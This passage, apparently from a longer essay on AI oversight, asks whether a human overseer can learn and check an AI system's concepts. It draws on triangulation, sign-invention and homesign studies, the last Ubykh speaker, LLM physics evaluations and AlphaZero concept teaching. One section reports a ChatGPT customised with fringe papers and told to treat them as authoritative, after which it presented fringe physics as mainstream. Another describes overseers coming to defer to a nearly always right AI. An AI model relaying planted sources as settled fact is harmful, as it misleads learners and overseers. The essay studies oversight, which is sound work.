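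The overseer needs such a technique too. If "brittle" means that losing any one power line would black out a city, the overseer can remove each line in a simulation and tell the AI that it was wrong about the 57th schedule. If the AI can offer only more labels, the overseer has nothing to check them against. But people can misapply a technique without noticing, and they usually find out from other people. Baker and Hacker's argument shows that a pair could share a rule, but it doesn't give the pair a reliable way to discover that they have both broken it.

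### Davidson's triangle

Donald Davidson took a position between these two in his essay "The Second Person" (1992). He thought that a speaker needs someone else to talk to, but not a community with shared rules. Two people could speak quite different languages, as long as each could understand the other. Verheggen (2018), in *Davidson's Semantic Externalism*, stresses that Davidson still considered meaning public, with no more to it than what a suitably equipped person can learn and observe.

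His argument starts with a child who says "table" when there is a table in the room. The table causes this remark, but so do the light reflected from the table and the signals in the child's optic nerve. If we consider the child alone, nothing makes the word mean the table rather than one of these other causes. An adult who also reacts to tables can notice that the child makes the same sound whenever one is present. The table is the cause their reactions have in common, so they can take the word to be about the table.

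Davidson called this triangulation. James, in *Triangulating Triangulation*, quotes his description of it as "mutual and simultaneous responses" by two or more creatures to the same things and to one another. Ludwig, in *Triangulation Triangulated*, points out that Davidson used the idea to explain both how words and thoughts come to be about particular things and how anyone gets the concept of objective truth. Once the adult expects the child to say "table" only when there is a table, the expectation can fail, as when the child says "table" about a bench. The two of them then have a use for the difference between what someone thinks and what is true.

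An obvious objection is that the argument is circular, because the adult must already be able to think to interpret the child. Also, when an expectation fails, the two of them learn that something is wrong but not who is wrong. The philosopher Meredith Williams disagreed with Davidson about how far language has to be social. Navia (2016) examines their dispute in *El debate Davidson* and looks for the minimum social conditions that would prevent Wittgenstein's paradox from returning.

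Even if Davidson is right that two speakers are enough, his triangle requires something in the world that both can check, and each must be able to correct the other. A human and an AI system may not meet these conditions. They can meet them easily when the AI predicts that a steel cable will snap under a load of 40 tonnes, because both can watch the cable and either may turn out to be wrong. But if the overseer can find out whether a schedule is brittle only by asking the AI, the overseer is reacting to the AI's words and not to something both can check.

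The same thing happens if the learner always defers. If they say "yes" whether the AI is right or wrong, their answer is no evidence either way. They could still use the AI's vocabulary, predict many of its verdicts and probably pass an examination that it set. If the AI was reliable, they would also believe many true things about the field. But they could not find its mistakes, which is an overseer's job. An AI that gives way whenever the learner objects does just as much damage, because the learner has no one else to correct them.

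### Signs invented by pairs and by groups

Fay, Garrod and colleagues (2010) studied how people build a means of communication with a single partner or within a group. Participants communicated by drawing, as in Pictionary, and could not speak or use letters or numbers. The things they had to draw included a theatre, a microwave, Brad Pitt and poverty. Some participants played 42 games with the same partner. Others, in groups of eight, also played 42 games, six with each of the other seven members.

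In both arrangements, the drawings quickly became simpler, and partners came to use the same ones. One pair's first drawing of a theatre had a stage, curtains, actors and an audience, but by the sixth game it was a line and two circles. In one group of eight, people at first drew the museum in several ways, including visitors looking at an exhibit and a building with a bone beside it. By the time they met their last partner, nearly everybody was drawing just a bone. Fay, Garrod and colleagues found that the groups' signs were as effective and efficient for their own users as those of the isolated pairs. On this evidence, two people can create a language that works well for the two of them.

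The difference appeared when outsiders had to learn the signs. In *The Cultural Evolution of Human Communication Systems in Different Sized Populations*, Fay and Ellison (2013) taught drawings from that experiment to students who had not taken part in it. Some students learned drawings from the start of the experiment, and others learned drawings from the end. A student saw a drawing for a second and a half, chose its meaning from a list of 20 and then saw the right answer. This continued until the student had identified each drawing correctly three times in a row, so the best possible score was 3 trials. After technical problems, results from 78 of the 104 students remained.

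| Trials needed to learn a drawing | From isolated pairs | From groups of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Early drawings | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| Late drawings | 4.34 | 3.88 |

Practice had made both kinds of drawing harder for outsiders, but the effect was larger for the pairs' drawings. The students needed 1.34 trials beyond the minimum to learn a late drawing from a pair, and 0.88 for one from a group. They also started to reproduce the groups' late drawings about half a second sooner and copied them more accurately. The late drawings from pairs and groups were equally simple, so simplicity doesn't explain the difference. Fay and Ellison think that the groups began with more alternative drawings for each meaning and ended up using the ones that still looked a little like what they stood for. An outsider can more easily connect a bone with a museum than work out what a line and two circles mean.

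An earlier study by Fay, Garrod and Roberts, *The fitness and functionality of culturally evolved communication systems* (2008), similarly found that signs from interacting communities were easier to learn and decode than signs from isolated pairs. An overseer taught by one AI system could therefore become fluent in a way of talking that is hard for anyone else to check. The effect is modest, though, and outsiders still learned the pairs' signs within a few minutes. The players also had to agree on labels for things they already knew, such as a theatre, whereas the overseer has to learn what the things are.

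*How to Create Shared Symbols* (Fay, Walker and colleagues, 2018), another study in this series, compared players who could interact directly with players who learned by observation. Observation alone was enough for signs to become more effective, simpler and more widely shared from game to game. But these gains vanished when the researchers broke the precedent for referring to something, and direct interaction produced the best signs. A second experiment separated two parts of interaction. Adopting the partner's signs mainly made communication more accurate, and getting feedback while drawing mainly made the signs more efficient. A learner who only watches and defers can apparently get quite far as long as the precedents stay in place.

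### Families with one signer

Some people live for decades with a language that only they use full-time. A deaf child in a hearing family, with no access to a sign language, often invents a system of gestures, which linguists call homesign. The child uses it for all communication, but the relatives use it only with the child and speak to one another.

Researchers can compare two groups of deaf people in Nicaragua: those in the community that formed in Managua, the capital, in 1978 and developed Nicaraguan Sign Language, and those who grew up as isolated homesigners. Richie, Yang and Coppola (2014), in *Modeling the Emergence of Lexicons in Homesign Systems*, followed four homesigners and nine of their hearing relatives and friends. In 2002, 2004, 2006 and 2011, the researchers showed each person pictures of familiar things and filmed the gestures the person used to describe them. They recorded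 which features each gesture represented. One person might describe a cow by its horns and by milking, and another by milking and drinking.

The families' gestures slowly became more alike. A typical change was like going from 92.5 to 96 per cent agreement with the homesigner. But in 2011, after well over 15 years of use, none of the nine relatives and friends fully agreed with their homesigner. The signers in Managua were running seminars by 1993 to spread their signs across the country, so they must have agreed on a basic vocabulary in less than 15 years. This evidence is indirect, and Richie and colleagues were still collecting data to confirm it.

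They then used a simulation to test whether the pattern of contact could explain the difference. It had five simulated people, each with a probability *p* of using a given sign for a given meaning. Whenever one of them communicated, the listener adjusted its own probability:

- if the speaker used the sign, new *p* = *p* + 0.01 × (1 − *p*)
- if the speaker did not use it, new *p* = 0.99 × *p*

A listener that starts at 0.5 therefore moves to 0.505 or 0.495. In the homesign version, one individual communicated with the other four, who never signed to each other. In the community version, everyone communicated with everyone else. With fixed patterns of contact, the community always reached complete agreement, after 260,000 interactions on average. The homesign version took 698,000, and in a fifth of the runs it had still not reached complete agreement after 2 million.

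This looks like a clear win for communities, but an experiment with real people complicated it. Richie, Hall and colleagues (2020), in *Converging evidence*, put 64 hearing students into groups of four and had them describe 25 objects using only gestures. In half the groups, everybody communicated with everybody. In the others, all communication went through one person at the hub. The researchers measured disagreement by entropy. If a proportion *p* of a group's descriptions of a cow include milking, then

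disagreement about milking = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

This value is 0 when everybody or nobody includes the feature, and 1 when they are evenly split. Adding the values for all the features gives the disagreement about the cow.

Disagreement fell faster over time in the fully connected groups than in the groups with a hub, but two pairs could communicate at once in the connected groups and only one pair could in the hub groups. When the researchers counted interactions instead of time, the hub groups agreed faster. Both differences were small, and the second became uncertain when the researchers left out one unusual group. The researchers suggest that the person at the hub sets a standard that the others only have to copy, whereas members of a connected group have to negotiate one.

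A learner should not be reassured by quickly coming to agree with a single AI system, because people who all copy the same speaker will agree just as quickly when that speaker is wrong.

Two people can also agree on gestures without understanding each other well. *Successful communication does not drive language development* (Carrigan and Coppola, 2017) tested how well the mothers of four adult homesigners understood their children. Each mother watched videos of her child describing simple events, such as a man kissing a woman, and chose the matching picture from four. Guessing would give 25 per cent. The mothers scored 46, 48, 53 and 75 per cent, although they had communicated with these children for at least 20 years. All four did better when a hearing child described the same events in Spanish. When the mothers had to work out who did what to whom, their most common error was to swap the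 two people, so they had apparently not learned the regular order in which their children made the gestures.

The researchers then showed the same videos to four deaf users of American Sign Language who had never met the homesigners. Each scored higher than the mother who had watched the same videos, and the difference was statistically significant in three of the four pairs. The ASL users had far more schooling than the mothers and had used a visual language since early childhood, so the comparison was uneven, but their scores show that the videos could be understood. Across eleven relatives, years spent with the homesigner made no difference to the score, while relatives who had started younger did better.

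This result is the most worrying one for an overseer with only one source. These families get by because their shared home and history fill in what the gestures don't convey. An overseer could likewise approve an AI system's routine plans for years without trouble, and still mix up who does what to whom when a plan arrives without its usual context. Someone who had never used the system but was well trained in a neighbouring field might understand that plan better.

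The homesigners offer some support for Baker and Hacker. They had made up orderly systems that nobody around them fully shared, so one speaker can evidently have a regular language that no one else has learned properly. In *Deaf homesigners can create the foundations of phonetics and phonology*, deaf children's pointing gestures had more sharply defined handshapes than their mothers' gestures, which means the children could not simply have copied this. A community does seem to add a preference for simple handshapes. According to *Community interactions and phonemic inventories in emerging sign languages*, homesigners use a large and complicated set of handshapes, and the preference appears only once there is a community of signers.

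### The last speaker of Ubykh

Linguists have sometimes had to learn a language from a single person. Ubykh came from the Black Sea coast around Sochi. In the nineteenth century, Russia killed or deported most of its speakers, and their descendants in Turkey gradually gave it up. Its last native speaker, Tevfik Esenç, died in October 1992, aged 88.

Esenç worked for years with the French linguist Georges Dumézil and his associate Georges Charachidzé, and several other linguists also came to learn from him. He had an excellent memory and quickly understood what they were trying to find out. Thanks largely to him, there are now detailed descriptions of Ubykh's sounds and grammar, recordings of him telling stories, and accounts of Ubykh myths and customs. The language has 84 consonants, more than any other documented language without clicks, and an earlier study, in 1934, had distinguished only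 about four-fifths of its sounds.

They could not recover a community of people using the language with one another, and attempts to revive Ubykh failed. The records contain a finite number of sentences, like the finite number of sums in Kripke's puzzle. A linguist who makes up a new Ubykh sentence can check it against the grammar, but since 1992 there has been no native speaker to say whether it sounds wrong.

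Esenç was a purist about Ubykh, and Dumézil regarded his way of speaking as the closest thing to a standard literary form. This made Esenç's habits very hard to separate from the rules of the language. If he rejected a word, he might have been reporting the view of all Ubykh speakers or only his own, and towards the end of his life nobody was left who could disagree. But linguists didn't depend on him entirely. They had the 1934 study and a dictionary that the Norwegian linguist Hans Vogt published in 1963. They could also compare Ubykh with Adyghe, a related language that still has many speakers and that Esenç also spoke.

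More importantly, Esenç had not always been the only speaker. He spent part of his childhood with grandparents who spoke Ubykh. When he corrected a linguist's pronunciation, he was passing on a standard that other people had once applied to him. An AI system whose concepts belonged to no human field would have had no earlier users of those concepts to correct it. Esenç still thought that others could correct his Ubykh. When he finished his work with Charachidzé, he asked forgiveness for any mistakes and invited anyone who knew the language better to speak up.

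## Does one AI system count as one expert?

Tevfik Esenç was the last speaker of Ubykh, but he had learned it from a community of speakers. Whether an AI system has also learned from a community depends on how its developers trained it.

A large language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing. Its answers about gravitational waves draw on the work of thousands of physicists, including many who disagreed with one another. A system trained by self-play has no such background. DeepMind's program AlphaZero, for example, learned chess without studying any human games. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, describes how such machines play millions of games against themselves, note which moves eventually lead to victory, and can beat anyone within a day or two. People supplied the rules, but no community of players taught the machine which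 positions are promising.

### A divided field at second hand

High-temperature superconductivity is a good test of whether a language model can relay a community's disagreements. Physicists have argued since 1986 about why certain ceramics carry current without resistance at unexpectedly high temperatures. For *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models* (Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues, 2025), a panel of 12 specialists wrote 67 questions about the field. Panel members then graded the answers of six AI systems without knowing which system wrote each one. One criterion was balance, meaning that an answer should alert readers to different views where specialists disagree.

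The specialists found the answers surprisingly competent. Google's NotebookLM did best overall, after the researchers gave it 1,726 experimental papers and told it to summarise the major points of view, which it sometimes overdid. But the systems also presented speculation as accepted fact and could not tell central theories from peripheral ones. Some cited early evidence about how electrons pair up in one group of materials and left out later work that had revised it, even when that work was in their database. These systems date from late 2024, so the grades are weak evidence about current ones, but the mistakes are what one would expect from a clever novice who had learned only by reading.

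In *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) used a newer model, GPT-5 mini, on a much larger scale. They took the most-cited tenth of each year's papers on superconductivity from 1950 to 2025, about 18,000 papers. The model scored each paper from 0 to 5 on how strongly it supported each of nine rival explanations. The scores reproduced a history that specialists recognise. At first, most papers favoured the idea that crystal vibrations bind electrons into pairs. After copper-based superconductors were discovered in the late 1980s, the field split into several camps, some of which have since faded. The scores changed little when the researchers reworded their instructions, and somewhat more when they switched to another model.

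A language model can therefore give a learner a rough account of who believed what, and when. But specialists helped produce this one by refining the list of nine explanations and writing 25 worked examples. The citation cut-off had also removed most of the papers that physicists ignored, so the model didn't have to filter them out. Cheng and colleagues add that their method doesn't reliably show whether one paper cites another to support or attack it.

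Disagreement can also appear inside a single system's reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models that reason at length before they answer. On 8,262 problems, R1's reasoning was 21 percentage points more likely to shift between perspectives than that of a similar model not trained to reason this way, after adjusting for length. While rewriting a sentence, for example, R1 proposed a phrase and then objected that the phrase added an idea missing from the original. Kim and colleagues used another AI model to identify these behaviours, and its labels agreed substantially with a human rater's. In a separate experiment, a small model developed these behaviours when the researchers rewarded it only for accuracy and correct formatting.

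A learner who can read such reasoning will see objections that a human expert might have kept to themselves. But an objection in a model's reasoning lasts only until the answer is finished, whereas Bob Spero worried about LIGO's noise for years, and Collins could go back and question him about it. The different voices in the reasoning also all come from the same training, so they may share the same blind spots.

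### Inherited words with new meanings

Many frontier models fall between the two kinds of source. Developers first train them on human writing, then use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. The reward often depends only on the final answer, so the model's reasoning doesn't have to stay close to ordinary human language. Two papers from October 2026 give different impressions of how far it departs from that language.

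Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define drift as follows:

drift = average over prompts of Σ *P*(text) × ln [*P*(text) ÷ *M*(text)]

Here *P* is the probability that people would write a given text, consisting of reasoning and an answer, *M* is the probability that the model would, and the sum covers every possible text. Drift is 0 if *P* and *M* are always equal, and it grows without limit as *M* approaches 0 for texts that people would write. Sullivan and Koller prove that training a model to imitate example texts keeps drift below a fixed limit, but rewarding only the final answer does not. They also prove that any limit on drift restricts how much reward the model can get.

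The second proof is less alarming than it sounds. People get hard problems wrong, so a model counts as having drifted further the closer it comes to never giving a wrong answer, even if it reasons in perfect English. Sullivan and Koller accept that the drift in this proof can come entirely from the answers. But they argue that if a model wrote the same mistaken reasoning as people and then gave correct answers, the words in that reasoning must have changed meaning.

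Their experiments bear more directly on the overseer. They found that drift arises when a model learns a task that its original version could not do, and that separate training runs drift in different ways even with the same starting model and data. One small model trained on school arithmetic problems confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it. Users of Anthropic's Claude models complain of a milder case, a style they call "Claudish", in which "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" means that only owners can merge. Anybody can learn that jargon in a minute, but the confusion about the dog is more dangerous because every word in it looks ordinary.

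*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found much less invention in reasoning models' use of the word "wait", which they often write before rechecking a step. Many people had thought that models discovered this habit through reinforcement learning. The study examined 18 models that went straight to reinforcement learning from a version that hardly used the word. Their accuracy on a mathematics test rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but 17 still hardly used "wait". When developers trained 14 such models on written examples of reasoning, 13 adopted it.

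Reinforcement learning did change how one open model, OLMo-3, used the inherited word "wait". After training, the model wrote it more than twice as often. When Kou and colleagues inserted arithmetic errors into the model's solutions, they found that "wait" had become a better indicator of real errors, but that the model also wrote it more readily.

On this evidence, a frontier model gets most of its vocabulary from people, but reinforcement learning can give a word a meaning that is specific to one model. An overseer who knows the ordinary meaning of "brittle" might take longer to notice that an AI uses it differently than an overseer who had never heard the word would. However, most of the evidence comes from models' working notes, and word meanings may drift less in the explanations that models write for people.

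### What language models have not heard

Collins thinks that even a model trained on a great deal of human writing has missed much of what makes a person a competent member of a group. He compares society to a cauliflower, whose florets consist of smaller florets. Nearly everyone in a society knows its language, the difference between truth and lies, and what counts as clean. Within the society are smaller groups such as scientists, who include physicists, who in turn include gravitational-wave physicists. A person belongs to many groups and learns what each one knows by immersion in it.

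Collins divides this immersion into three stages. In primary socialisation, children learn to speak and acquire moral concepts at home. In secondary socialisation, they learn writing and their first technical ideas at school. In tertiary socialisation, people learn a specialist language and its skills through higher education or an apprenticeship. A language model starts most of the way through the second stage.

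Collins speculates that the first stage teaches a child what truth is, because parents keep calling the same thing by the same name. A child whose parents called an object a rattle one day and a dog the next would never learn to name things. Small groups of research scientists create the same stability by agreeing on what they are looking at and admitting few strangers. A language model, by contrast, is trained on text from everybody. Collins argues that a baby who could miraculously read, and had the whole internet instead of a family, would form no stable picture of the world either, so his objection doesn't depend on whether machines are conscious.

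Developers try to make up for the missing childhood by having people rate a model's answers and training it on the ratings. Collins calls this retrospective socialisation and worries about who decides what it should contain. A referee told him that his paper was out of date before publication, because a newer ChatGPT no longer invented titles for his books. Collins replied that he would want to know how the developers had fixed this. He also admitted that he would have no chance of passing an Imitation Game about AI.

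Collins and Thorne make a more specific argument, which matters more for an overseer. New scientific ideas begin as talk within small, closed groups whose members trust one another. Hardly anyone writes about an idea at this stage, which they consider good because most new ideas are useless. The ideas that survive gradually reach preprints and journals, where they become available to language models. Someone who learned a field from a model would know its settled results well, but might never hear about a doubt that specialists had only discussed over lunch.

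Collins and Thorne also think that models seem to get cleverer mainly because people keep writing down solutions to more problems. In April 2025, they gave 20 models a variant of the Monty Hall puzzle. In the standard puzzle, one of three boxes hides a car and the others hide goats. A contestant picks a box, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant can improve the odds of winning the car by switching to the third box. In the variant, the players have survived an apocalypse. All 20 models still recommended switching. Collins and Thorne kept the answers of ten people, and all ten considered that a survivor might prefer the goat. They predicted that models would get this right once people had published discussions of it.

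Collins and Thorne make two concessions. First, they see no reason why machines shouldn't contribute to what they call hypernormal sciences, such as molecular biology. Specialists in these sciences agree so completely on their methods that research consists of solving many set puzzles. Second, they can imagine placing a model among gravitational-wave physicists, where it could learn from their speech as Collins did, though like him it would lack their general training.

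### An impossible black hole

Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, looked for mistakes that a member of the field would not make. They told a panel of language models that LIGO had detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses spiralling together with a neutron star of 10 solar masses, and asked them to write up the finding for a physics journal.

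No such detection could have happened, for two reasons. A neutron star, the collapsed core of a dead star, cannot be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses. LIGO also could not detect a pair with such a heavy member. Heavier pairs produce lower-frequency waves, too low for the bank of predicted signals that physicists compare with the data to work out the masses. Only one or two models noticed the first problem, and none noticed the second. The main text doesn't name the models in the panel. The paper's other tests, in November 2025, used ChatGPT 5.1, a model well behind the best ones of late 2026.

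The probe is only weak evidence that models do worse because they lack access to physicists' conversation. Textbooks give the mass limit for neutron stars, and physicists have often published LIGO's frequency range. Both facts were very probably in the models' training data, but the models failed to use them when the request took the detection for granted. For a learner, this failure is as bad as ignorance, because beginners' questions often contain false assumptions. In conversation, a physicist would have interrupted this question to challenge its assumption.

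Another question from Collins and colleagues fits the argument about speech better. They asked whether detectors like LIGO could pick up a symmetrical "breathing" gravitational wave. Some models' suggestions ignored the fact that nobody can turn a detector with arms kilometres long. This is so obvious to people who work with the instrument that they would seldom write it down. Collins and colleagues concede that it took expertise to think of these questions and that the failures are perhaps not so surprising.

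The paper also shows how easily someone can change whose views a model relays. Two physicists chose ten papers on each of two subjects from viXra, an archive of fringe physics. Their colleagues uploaded each set to a customised ChatGPT, with instructions to treat the papers as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream work. The version for gravitational waves gave a fluent account in which the waves are not ripples in spacetime. The physicists scored every answer from ordinary ChatGPT between 6 and 10 out of 10, and scored the altered versions close to zero. The non-physicists on the team could not have told the difference without help. A learner whose only source was one of the altered versions would have mistaken fringe views for mainstream physics.

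### Fifty unpublished calculations

Collins and Thorne conclude that language models fail as soon as they meet kinds of question that nobody has written about. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 50 problems from across theoretical physics that, to the researchers' knowledge, had no public answers. A world expert could typically solve one in a day or less, but an expert in a neighbouring specialty would need considerably longer. One problem required the four-dimensional version of a published calculation about black holes in five-dimensional spacetime. Two of the weaker agents simply reused the five-dimensional formulas.

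GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved 49 of the 50 at an average cost of less than $3 each. Without web access, it and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each solved 46, from which Chandra and colleagues infer that such models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. They at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but when they consulted the specialists who had set those problems, the specialists found subtle errors in their own solutions and Astra's answers were all correct.

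Collins and Thorne could reply that these are the set puzzles of a hypernormal science. Chandra and colleagues call them "turn-the-crank" problems, which extend an existing result by known techniques. But they also mention that AI agents have solved important open problems in mathematics, including the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. No one had reduced that problem to a routine puzzle. Evidently, a machine can do original technical work without primary socialisation.

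None of the 50 problems, however, was about whether physicists take a certain paper seriously or trust its author. Physicists ignored one fringe paper partly because they had never heard of its author, a judgment that did not involve calculation. Chandra and colleagues report that physicists broadly share a sense of which problems are interesting, and that current agents do not seem to have it. When asked to propose new problems, agents dwell on details that people find dull, and they are poor at replacing a problem that is too hard with an easier one that is just as interesting. Chandra and colleagues base this on their own experience and conversations, and acknowledge that others may have found otherwise.

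An overseer may need this social knowledge less than a physicist does. Physicists rely on reputations partly because they have too much to read, and an AI system that can check every calculation in a thousand papers has less need for that shortcut. But checking calculations won't reveal whether a laboratory is careless with its measurements. To judge that, the overseer still needs to know what people in the field think of the laboratory, which they may never have written down.

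### What each kind of source can supply alone

The two kinds of source differ in how much of a community's work they can do for a learner.

| What a community supplies | Language model in a field with human members | Self-play system in a field with none |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with practice | Calculations directly, but laboratory work only as people have described it | Yes, because the system does the work itself |
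| Visible disagreement | Published disputes, at second hand | No dispute that anyone has held in earnest |
| Mutual correction | Only where the learner can check a result independently | Only where the learner can check a result independently |
| Knowledge of what to ignore | Much of it for older work, less for new work | No papers or reputations to know about |
| Judges of fluency | One judge, though human ones exist elsewhere | One judge, and no others anywhere |

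In an established field, a language model draws on more of the literature than any one expert, but it is still only one examiner. Someone who learned from it could later talk to practitioners, such as physicists, who would soon find the gaps. A self-play system is closer to the work than any language model describing other people's experiments, but this helps a learner only if what the system does can be put into words. Researchers have made an early attempt at this by extracting chess concepts from AlphaZero.

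The hardest case is an AI system that is nearly always right in a field with no human practitioners. If a system is often wrong, some of its plans will visibly fail, and an overseer can learn from the failures. If it is nearly always right, an overseer who disagrees with it will nearly always be mistaken, and will sensibly learn to defer to it. Having seen few bad plans and got into the habit of approving plans, the overseer could then miss a rare but serious mistake. An overseer can check a chess move by playing the game out, but can't check a plan this way if its effects take decades to appear.

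Even the people who ran TheoPhysEval marked some correct answers as wrong. They discovered the mistakes because specialists could rework the problems. If an overseer rejected a sound plan in a field that only the AI understood, the AI would be the only specialist they could consult.

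## Can people learn concepts that only a machine has?

A machine-only concept is a distinction that an AI system uses but no human community has a word or practice for. AlphaZero may have such concepts because it learned chess by playing against itself. Strong players have studied its games and picked out patterns, but they described those patterns in terms they already had. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the program's internal workings for concepts that people might have missed, then tried to teach these concepts to four of the world's best players. Their study is probably the closest test so far of whether a person can learn something from a machine that no other person could have taught them.

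### Finding a concept inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. For each position, the network outputs promising moves and an estimate of who is winning, and the search uses these to explore possible continuations. Every layer of the network also produces a long list of numbers for the position, called activations. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers, so they could write it as a vector *v* and measure how strongly it is present in a position with activations *z* by the product *v* · *z*. Research on other networks gives this assumption a surprising amount of support, but the method would miss any concept that AlphaZero stores in a more complicated way.

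To find a known concept, researchers can collect positions that contain it. Schut and colleagues didn't know what they were looking for, so they compared the continuation that AlphaZero chose with one that its search had rated lower. If a concept explains the choice, it should be more strongly present at every step of the chosen continuation. This gives an optimisation problem:

choose *v* to minimise ‖*v*‖₁, subject to *v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*

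Here *z*⁺ₜ stands for the activations after *t* steps of the chosen continuation, and *z*⁻ₜ for those after *t* steps of the rejected one. The L1 norm, ‖*v*‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values of *v*'s entries. Keeping it small makes *v* sparse, with most entries at zero, which removes irrelevant information. A vector of zeros would satisfy the condition trivially, so the real calculation presumably requires some minimum difference. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, Schut and colleagues reversed the inequality.

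The researchers took positions where two versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale, which rates chess players, so the stronger one would score about 61 per cent against the weaker. The ideas that separate two such strong versions are probably ones AlphaZero learned late in training.

Many of the vectors this procedure produces are useless because they describe a familiar idea or fit only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether each concept could be taught to another AI. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program less than 20 per cent of the time on positions exemplifying the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. For the concepts they illustrate, 50 passes through a small set of examples brought the student to a level that would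 otherwise have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of self-play training. The student learned much less from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

The other filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues fed grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's own games through the network, and worked out the main directions along which the activations varied in each. They then tried to rebuild every concept vector from the same number of directions of each kind:

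novelty = error when rebuilding *v* from human games − error when rebuilding *v* from AlphaZero's games

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every number of directions they used, which eliminated 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had passed the teaching test. Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would therefore pass the teaching test, and 17 or 18 of those would also pass the novelty test.

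The novelty score shows that an idea fits AlphaZero's games better than grandmasters' games, as represented in AlphaZero's own network, but it doesn't prove that no human has ever had the idea. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that a discovered concept may be closely related to known ones, such as sacrificing material for a long-term advantage. The new part may be the kind of position in which AlphaZero applies it.

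### Teaching four grandmasters

All four grandmasters had won a world championship title of some kind. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each of three phases. In the first phase, they tried to find the best continuation in each position. In the second, they saw the same positions with AlphaZero's solutions. In the third, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept or described any of the concepts to them.

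| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The earlier preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gives the fourth grandmaster's final score as 44 per cent, which would be 7 of 16. Either way, all four improved. Their scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

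Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. That standard error looks too small. The average comes from thirteen whole-number changes that add up to 11, with eight rises and two falls. Their standard error must be at least 0.3, so the gain is less than three standard errors above zero. This is still reasonable evidence that the players got better at the puzzles.

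One grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for a certain concept before teaching and two of four afterwards. In one of the earlier puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, attacking a knight and tempting Black to chase the bishop away with a pawn, and only then retreated to e3. The detour, which looks like a waste of time, is useful because the pawn's advance weakens the protection around Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade, and come out better. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

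In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move that prepared a pawn sacrifice beside White's own king. The grandmaster missed this too, and after studying the solution called the queen move useful but the pawn advance "not natural". Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses for long-term goals, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces. They admit that this description may not capture it, and that it isn't obvious what the two puzzles have in common. They also mapped how the concept relates to named concepts, and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces.

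In the preprint, Schut and colleagues also describe a concept that a grandmaster did not learn, in which AlphaZero puts space (control of more of the board) ahead of material (the total value of the pieces). Every serious player knows both terms. Schut and colleagues think AlphaZero differs from people partly in how it weighs such factors, so a learner can know the terms and still not weigh the factors as the machine does. They mention overthinking as another possible reason for poor scores.

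### What the grandmasters brought with them

The study had no control group of grandmasters who went through the same phases without AlphaZero's solutions, or with solutions to unrelated puzzles. Players who see a series of strange but excellent moves may just start looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they think that players at this level search for unobvious ideas anyway. They did include a comparison when they trained the AI student, and found that it learned more from examples of a concept than from random positions. They couldn't do the same for people with only four human participants, and they call the study a proof of concept.

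The scoring also took AlphaZero's move as the right answer, which is reasonable in chess because AlphaZero is far stronger than any human. But if AlphaZero had misjudged a position, a grandmaster who had learned the same mistake would have scored a point, and one who found a better move would have lost one. The grandmasters could partly guard against this by following a continuation to its end and judging whether White was better. An overseer reading a plan in a field that no human has mastered may not recognise a good outcome.

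The participants were also already experts. Schut and colleagues chose them partly because they suspected that only people at the frontier of human knowledge could go beyond it. They cite the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best from tasks they can't quite manage alone but can manage with help. The grandmasters had spent their lives in a community that had explained sacrifices, weak squares and exposed kings to them, and they used this background to make sense of AlphaZero's solutions. An overseer who comes to a field with no human practitioners has had no such preparation.

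AlphaZero's ideas also overlap with human ones, even though it never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between its representations and human chess concepts. The overlap may be smaller in the part of a network that produces the strongest play. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a different network, which plays at grandmaster level. The study could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in the network's early layers, but with only 50 to 65 per cent in its deeper ones. The grandmasters may have been learning the part of machine chess that is most similar to human chess.

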